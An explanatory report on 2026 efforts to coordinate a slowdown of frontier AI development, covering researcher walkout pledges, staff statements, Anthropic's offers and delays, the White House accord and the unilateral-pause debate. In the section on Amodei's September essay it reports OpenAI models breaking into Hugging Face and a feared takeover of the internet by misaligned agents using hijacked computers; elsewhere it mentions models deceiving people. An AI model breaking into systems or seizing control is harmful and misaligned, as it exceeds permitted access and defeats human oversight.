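A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed an unpaid threshold pledge. Its author drew partly on the example of synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped working on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

Organisers would first survey employees of frontier developers, asking whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. If enough employees were supportive, organisers would then collect signatures on a secure website. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer signed. The proposal does not set K or N. Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or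 keep coming to work but refuse all work except safety research. The provisional list of developers was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then, the website would show only the number of signers at each developer, under labels such as "Org. A". The count addresses the weakness that Tabarrok identified, because a researcher who can see 98 signatures at another company has some reason to expect more. The author thought the signatures would also be stronger evidence of concern than those on an ordinary open letter, since the signers would have offered to make a sacrifice.

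The author had not fully solved the problem of verification. Organisers would have to confirm each signer's job without alerting the employer, and the author doubted that a work email address could be authenticated without risk. Signers would have to trust the organisers' count because they could not inspect the secret list. Checking that people stopped work would be harder still. Once the names were public, colleagues could see who had stayed away from work, but not whether someone who claimed to have switched to safety research had done so.

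The author also wanted signers to be able to withdraw, for instance if they changed employer. Without a deadline for withdrawing, nervous signers could leave just as the count approached N.

The threshold means signers don't have to act alone, but they may still face consequences for acting together. Employers would learn their names when the walkout began and could dismiss people who left against orders. Some researchers could not afford months without pay. Those on H-1B visas, which the US grants to skilled workers, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Researchers in China might face closer government scrutiny and penalties beyond losing a job. A larger N gives signers some protection, since a company can replace 20 people more easily than 500, but it also makes the pledge less likely to take effect.

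One commenter on the proposal suggested that AI progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The commenter also wanted signers to explicitly promise to work on safety, and estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. The author replied that companies were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that the time when researchers could have a major impact might be ending. The author also pointed out that the list already included Meta and xAI.

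The first objection soon became stronger. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Researchers may still decide what to build and which results to trust, but a company whose models write most of its code can continue more of its work without them.

### All five developers or any four

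The proposal requires N signatures at every developer, so one reluctant workforce can block it. For five developers with the same independent chance of reaching N, the table compares a rule that needs all five with one that needs any four.

| Chance that each developer reaches N | All five | At least four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 34% |

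At 0.8, the looser rule more than doubles the chance of a walkout. However, the chances are not independent, since a serious accident would alarm researchers everywhere at once. The strict rule is therefore more likely to produce a walkout than the table suggests.

Under the looser rule, the four developers could lose ground to the fifth. In 56% of the cases where the rule takes effect at 0.8, the fifth developer has not reached N and keeps working with its full staff. Its employees are also likely to be the least worried about safety. If it starts four months behind and the others lose a year of progress, it could end up eight months ahead. After a three-month walkout, it would still be behind. The organisers could therefore set a short walkout if four developers qualify and a longer one if all five do.

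The looser rule also brings back the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others, because each developer's staff can hope that the other four will be enough. Under the strict rule, they know that the walkout cannot happen without them. If this temptation lowered each developer's chance from 0.8 to 0.6, the looser rule would succeed 34% of the time, barely more than the strict rule's 33%.

Chinese participation matters even more under the strict rule. If the five American developers on the author's list each have an 80% chance of reaching N and the two Chinese developers each have a 20% chance, the chance that all seven reach it is only 1.3%. Leaving out the Chinese developers raises this to 33%, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign. The author asked readers whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile.

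### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Two months later, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July that did not require them to give anything up. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

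The statement did not call for any company to slow down at that point, and it did not commit its signers to stop work under any conditions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

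A copy of the list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Simon Willison reported a total of 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

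Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The number of signers is a poor guide to how many people would join a walkout. Mowshowitz quotes estimates, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. About a quarter of those who signed on the first day withheld their names from the public list. Many of them worked at Anthropic, even though its chief executive had signed. Their reasons may have varied, but a pledge that published every name and put jobs at risk would probably attract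 fewer people.

### Why they signed

Signers agreed on the request but disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace was not yet dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt to pace AI development to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a plan researched beforehand would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

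Several researchers described the trap in the two-developer example. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. In Moore's view, any slowdown would have to be international and enforceable.

Others valued the list itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped it would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies could see that the others wanted to slow down too. An assurance contract depends on people believing this about each other. However, the statement shows only that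 many people want the option of a slowdown. A researcher deciding whether to walk out needs to know how many colleagues would do the same.

### Objections to the statement

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the statement progress but too soft. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he said its opening, which says a better future "is not guaranteed", was like engineers describing the benefits of a bridge that might collapse. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

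One reader of Mowshowitz's post also criticized the letter's choice of audience. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, and that this one would not persuade a US government unwilling to give international bodies control over important technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give officials political cover to act.

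The statement also leaves the signers' own companies free to continue developing AI. Amodei and other senior signers have far more power over the pace of AI than most people who sign open letters, and they could have offered to slow down under stated conditions. Competitive pressure explains why they did not promise an unconditional pause, but it does not explain the lack of a conditional promise.

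### Asking chief executives for a promise

Campaigners had already asked for such a promise on 21 March 2026, when the "Stop the AI Race" march went to the San Francisco offices of AI companies. The marchers wanted the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development if every other major developer in the world credibly did the same. The organiser, Trazzi (2026), wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that he expected about 140 people and planned stops at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He linked the protest to Anthropic's removal of its earlier commitment to pause. The writer Robin Sloan joined because the demand was clear and companies could conceivably meet it.

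The condition made the demand easier to accept than the one at a London march three weeks earlier. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people at the march called on chief executives to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had answered a similar question in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to an account quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as artificial general intelligence came near. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the question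 as covering every country as well as every company.

Hassabis agreed to advocate a pause, which is less than the marchers later asked for. He did not promise that Google DeepMind would stop, and he did not say when a pause would start, how long it would last or how it would be checked. At the same meeting, Amodei also said that a slower pace would be better for the world, but he thought an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

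A chief executive would risk little by making the promise, even in the marchers' full wording. If each of five rivals had an independent 50% chance of credibly stopping, the promise would have only a 3% chance of taking effect. Even if every chief executive made it, the promise would not start a pause, because nobody would have to stop first. Having them all sign one text with a common start date would solve this, but an explicit agreement would expose the US companies that signed to antitrust risk.

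In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development. Amodei's essay, which White describes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, followed later that month.

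## Offers by company leaders in 2026 to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, almost eight weeks before the staff statement of July, Anthropic described the circumstances in which it expected to slow down. The offer comes near the end of *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, a research body within the company.

### The June offer

Most of the essay presents evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude must make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Models were still weaker than people at choosing which problems to work on. If they overcame that weakness, they could build their own successors, and the rare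 faults in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

Favaro and Clark conclude that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They write that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The table sorts the offer into the five parts of a conditional commitment.

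| Part | What the June essay provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | None, though the essay says a credible pause must specify one |
| Matching condition | Other developers at or near the frontier also slow down or stop. A meaningful pause needs several well-resourced ones, in more than one country, stopping under the same conditions |
| Promised act | Anthropic slows down or temporarily pauses, with no stated rate or length |
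| Evidence | Each developer can verify that the others have stopped, using systems that do not yet exist |
| Exit | None, though the essay says a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who adjudicates |

Anthropic did not name the companies that would have to match it, though Fortune (2026) presumed that it meant competitors such as OpenAI. It is also unclear how many developers would have to stop. Suppose OpenAI and a leading Chinese developer both stop and can prove it, but Google DeepMind carries on. The pause might count as meaningful because several developers in more than one country have stopped, but Anthropic could say that its condition is unmet because one frontier developer has not.

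Verification is the harder requirement. Favaro and Clark distinguish it from detection, which requires only noticing that a rival may be training a model, and they consider even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. The inputs to training have many other uses, and a developer that continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can verify difficult agreements, but add that such regimes took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long.

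The offer therefore placed no limit on Anthropic's training in June. Anthropic's immediate promises were to research verification with others, help build the systems a credible slowdown would need, and talk with policymakers and other AI companies. The promise to slow down is worded as a prediction of what Anthropic would do, which leaves more room to change course than "we will".

### Why rivals did not take it up

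OpenAI wanted governments rather than private companies to set the rules, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic is right*. This position has some logic, since a government can bind every developer in its territory and demand evidence that companies would not give each other. But it neither accepts Anthropic's condition nor proposes another, and it leaves open what companies should do until governments act. *Anthropic is right* argues that companies need a shared way to slow down before then, because a government that waits for a disaster will have to improvise.

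An agreement on Anthropic's terms would also need more than one government. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, described the offer as an extremely complex process of arms control.

The timing is another reason to doubt the offer, which Anthropic made less than six months before selling shares to the public. Making the offer required no sacrifice, because it takes effect only when rivals in several countries stop, under a verification system nobody has built. It may have helped the sale, because the same essay gave prospective investors detailed evidence that Claude was making Anthropic's engineers more productive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* remarked that the call to be ready to slow down came from one of the fastest-moving companies.

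A matching condition protects the company that makes the offer, so any sound conditional commitment requires little of that company until others respond. That alone does not make the offer insincere. The more serious weakness of the June offer is that no rival could have tested it, because a rival that wanted to accept would not have known what to stop, for how long, or how to prove that it had stopped. If Anthropic had named a date and a limit on training runs, others would at least have learned something about a rival that refused.

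### What Amodei offered in September

By late summer, some developers had briefly slowed their work after safety incidents, as OpenAI did in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself when to slow down. Anthropic had promised to explain within weeks how it would contribute to a coordinated effort.

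On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

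Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause, such as those of 2023, made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling models that can. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

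The plan has three steps, and Anthropic made only the first of them unconditional.

| Step | Who must act | Does Anthropic wait for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access | Each frontier developer | No. It commits now and asks governments to require the same of other developers |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier developers in democracies, partly with government support | Yes |
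| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Yes |

The step Anthropic takes alone is to accept embedded evaluators, who check whether a company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. This does not slow development, but Amodei calls such evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace. Anthropic was providing the evidence a conditional commitment would need before that commitment existed. This partly addresses a problem with the June offer, in which each side needed to verify the others but nobody had agreed to be inspected first. Rivals could now learn more about Anthropic's conduct without first accepting inspection themselves, though they still did not know what Anthropic would do if they slowed down.

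Amodei acknowledges that if companies in democracies slow down in the second step by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Amodei later put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The extra year or two hoped for in the essay is longer than that, so the second step could not safely provide it unless the lead grew or Chinese developers slowed as well. They might slow somewhat in any case, since in Gan's model a follower learns less once the leader stops. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI chips, which could preserve or widen the lead. The rest of the extra time would have to come from the third step, which Amodei expects to be only partly possible.

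### What the other leaders endorsed

The heads of three rival developers replied publicly within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies in order, with times in US Eastern Time.

| Time | Who | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" |
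| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct, but said the details needed working through |

Musk's reply was the most surprising, because SpaceX had been missing from the staff statement in July. It was also the least specific. Hassabis endorsed a direction and reserved judgement on the details. As Berkowitz quotes them, none of the three replies contains a condition or a promise that one could apply to. None includes a date, a rate of progress, a limit on training or an offer to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

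Altman came closest to giving something up. He said in an interview published the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale may relieve pressure from investors, but it does not slow the training of models. Altman was also willing to start work without legislation or an antitrust exemption, which removed one possible condition, but he did not say what the work would be.

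The leaders may not have agreed on what they were endorsing. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm it. He said it does not mean halting training or technical progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. A company that finished its safety work quickly could satisfy Amodei's description without delaying anything, but under the AI Futures Project's definition it would still have to wait if the target date were later.

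Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he argues that financial markets add to the problem. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for restraint. If a company follows through on its offer to slow down, its share price may therefore fall before any rival overtakes it.

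The statements, made by four leaders within nine hours, still gave each company some reassurance that others were willing to act. A count of signatures was meant to do the same for researchers in the walkout proposal. But a leader who privately planned to carry on could have posted the same words as one who planned to slow down. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made this point by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government, or be seen as seeking rules that would favour them.

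### Trump's answer and the White House accord

President Trump did not offer the government support that Amodei's second step needed. On 14 September, two days after the essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September, the administration instead announced a voluntary agreement with the companies. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

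OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions internal controls. The standards include protection against AI systems gaining access they should not have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

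Trump called the accord "morally binding", so in practice a company that breaks it risks its reputation but not a fine. None of the terms in these accounts requires a company to slow down. Basu sums them up as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules later. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

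The accord removed an obstacle to earlier offers, because the companies signed one text together and none had to go first. The president's presence also made it harder for any of them to stay away. The companies could have used the same kind of agreement to limit training runs or set a shared waiting period. They agreed to auditing instead, which is far less of a burden on a company than delay and which Anthropic had already promised to accept even if rivals did not.

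Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and later credited it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. If the signatories let outside evaluators in, rivals will find it easier to trust a later agreement on the pace of development. Sacks, by contrast, treated the accord as the companies accepting their responsibility and thought little remained to be done.

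The third step of Amodei's plan fared no better. By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic had said in June that a meaningful pause needed developers in several countries to take part, so Trump's position meant that its largest condition could not be met.

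### The steps Anthropic took alone

In November Anthropic went beyond offering to slow down and announced delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out several steps that Anthropic had taken or would take regardless of what its rivals did.

The largest offer was Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which it had decided were not yet good enough for the next generation. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new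 essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause in releases does not by itself slow research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, but the waiting period delays that use by two weeks.

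None of these steps depends on a rival, so they are not conditional commitments. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy did not clearly require them, since the company had not shown that it held a secure lead or that every close competitor had strong safeguards. The steps partly met Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government. Unlike the June offer, the announcement of the delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when it risked disappointing shareholders.

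Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be almost half of a three-month lead. Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would really be giving anything up. One suggested that it might have just finished pretraining another model and would spend the time and computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would lose trust for a minor gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. A rival that has only the essay cannot tell whether the pause would be real, though an embedded evaluator who could see the earlier training schedule might be able to.

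In the same essay, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the June offer. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The first reason would be much weaker for the kind of pause the June essay described, one that Chinese developers verifiably joined. The other two would still apply to a joint pause. At the least, rivals now have reason to read the June offer as a promise to slow down rather than stop.

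### The 60 to 90 days Anthropic wants in law

Amodei asks for legislation with a much longer waiting period than the one Anthropic has adopted. The period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to draw a line within recursive self-improvement, which covers a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter training data or make chips work more efficiently. At the other, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow. The waiting period guarantees people some time with each new model before it helps make the next.

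Anthropic accepts 14 days by itself and will accept 60 to 90 days if a law imposes them on its competitors too. Its Responsible Scaling Policy makes a similar distinction, with one list of what Anthropic will do alone and another of what the whole industry should do. A law would have the same effect as a matching condition without requiring companies to judge each other's conduct, and it would avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

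The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. The others are risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could also block releases or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, supports much of this in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that block a model when its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. Lifland warns that decisions to block a model would involve contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

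A US law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown could make the risks "very small", as Amodei hopes. The AI Futures Project thinks reducing the risks that much would take many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead allows.

### What rivals did in return

No rival appears to have announced a matching pretraining delay or waiting period by early December. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2 December 2026) describes OpenAI as also wanting to pace the frontier, but Altman had already expressed that wish in September. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post said, without giving evidence, that OpenAI's own safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay. Even if that is true, OpenAI was responding to its own incidents and not to Anthropic's restraint.

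Two days is too short to judge the response to the November essay. The offer of embedded evaluators had been open since September, and there has been some movement on it. Five other companies signed the accord, which calls for outside evaluators.

Amodei expects competition, more than promises, to lead others to follow. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts staff and customers, which gives its competitors a reason to copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

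This could work well for embedded evaluators, which a competitor can copy at moderate cost. It works less well for delay, because a company that copies a six-week delay gives up the advantage it just gained from the first company's delay. Mowshowitz raises two other doubts. Job candidates at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company likes to hear it, which would give competitors a false idea of its importance. A company that stays at the frontier to pull others towards safety also pushes them to build more powerful AI faster.

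The commenter who said that OpenAI had slowed down too also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think that rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would lower the chance from 80% to 60%, so it would be a bad choice even for people who consider a 20% risk of disaster terrible. Anthropic would still have a strong reason to want everyone to slow down if that raised the chance above 80%. But a rival could reason the same way about itself, as it could with Anthropic's own argument for staying at the frontier.

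### How much time the steps would buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with a model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland reports delays to two milestones: AI that can do all AI research as well as the best people, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock instead estimated how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

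| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
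| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions and depend on generous assumptions. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count. The 14-day estimates assume the wait continues throughout the period of accelerating progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

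A simplified example shows why a short wait can cause a longer delay. Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did. During a 14-day wait the company continues with its old model and completes work that the new one would have done in seven days, so it loses seven days. If it trains four such models before reaching a milestone, it loses 28 days in total. In general, a wait of *L* days costs

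*L*(1 − 1/*s*)

days per model, where *s* is how many times faster research becomes with the new model. If each model speeds up research by only 20%, the loss is a little over two days per model. A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and more as recursive self-improvement takes hold. The effect also accumulates, which helps to explain why the estimated delays are longer for the later milestone.

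A single pretraining delay does not accumulate in this way. Anthropic's researchers can keep using existing models to develop better training methods, so the next run may start six weeks late but progress faster. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but still considers the delay less important than a lasting 14-day wait. Six weeks can still matter commercially if a product reaches customers that much later than a competitor's. The delay can therefore do a company serious commercial harm while doing little to postpone the danger, although the extra time may still serve the delay's stated purpose of improving the model's alignment and security.

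The benefit to the world also depends on whether rivals wait. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead of its closest rival, and a series of 14-day waits delays it by four weeks. If the rival does not wait, it reaches the milestone one week before Anthropic, and the world gains only three weeks. If both wait, the world gains four weeks and Anthropic keeps its lead. The difference grows with longer waits, since a 60-day rule that delayed Anthropic by 126 days would still gain the world only three weeks if Anthropic alone followed it. The United States as a whole has more room to delay, since even the five months at the top of Lifland's range is shorter than a lead of 6 to 12 months over China.

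Anthropic has not yet combined these steps into a standing policy on pace. It said in a 19 October roadmap that rules to stop the release of dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research. It plans to produce a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The delayed pretraining run could begin the same month, so Anthropic may not have published any rule on when to slow down again by the time it has to decide whether to start the run.

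## Pausing first and resuming if rivals do not follow

A developer that wants a joint pause can stop first, invite others to join, and restart if they do not, as the Soviet Union did with its nuclear tests in 1985. Anthropic also moved first, in a sense, when it delayed pretraining for six weeks, but it did not tie the length of the delay to what rivals did. In November 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued about the strategy of pausing first.

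### How Irving's pause would work

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that one frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could begin without anyone else's consent:

1. The company announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or it may also stop small-scale research that aims to make models more capable.
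2. The company defines the pause itself, in terms of the teams and projects it already has. It offers to adapt and strengthen the definition with other companies and countries, so that the pause gradually becomes compatible with what they do.
3. Staff who worked on capabilities keep their jobs and move to products or to alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend.
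4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, training resumes.

In the conditional commitments described so far, a developer stops only if its rivals do too. In Irving's version, the company decides on its own when to pause, and how long it stays paused depends on what its rivals do.

A company can define its own pause much faster than several companies can agree on a definition, and with less disruption to its other work. But a rival that wants to match the pause has to know what counts as matching, and a company choosing alone may stop only the work it values least. The choice of what to stop matters a great deal, since Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only days. Stopping small-scale research as well would delay them more, but outsiders would find that part harder to check.

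### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander's essay "Against SURA" criticises a more drastic plan, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He defines its supporters as people who call for this "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). He attributes three demands to them. The first is that companies that take alignment seriously stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. The second is that these companies' employees quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their employer is morally better than its competitors. The third is that countries ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if they expect other countries, such as China, to carry on.

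Alexander supports a pause that everyone joins. In Mowshowitz's summary, he divides strategies into Plan A, which works towards a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. Plan A is better but will probably fail, so many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C. SURA would take the careful companies and their staff out of the race, giving up Plan C for a better chance of trying Plan A. Alexander thinks SURA may not even help Plan A.

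Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and a critic of Plan C, describes the plan's steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under the plan, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up. The careful companies therefore need to save their lead for the end, and a company that pauses alone today uses some of it early.

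In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics writer Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. Decker argues that careful companies reduce risk through costly measures such as extra monitoring and delay, which they can sustain only with a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and competition would push everyone towards riskier strategies. Anthropic makes much the same argument in its policy and repeated it in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

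Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the actions in dispute help both Plan A and Plan C to some degree. Extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable forms to help it on balance.

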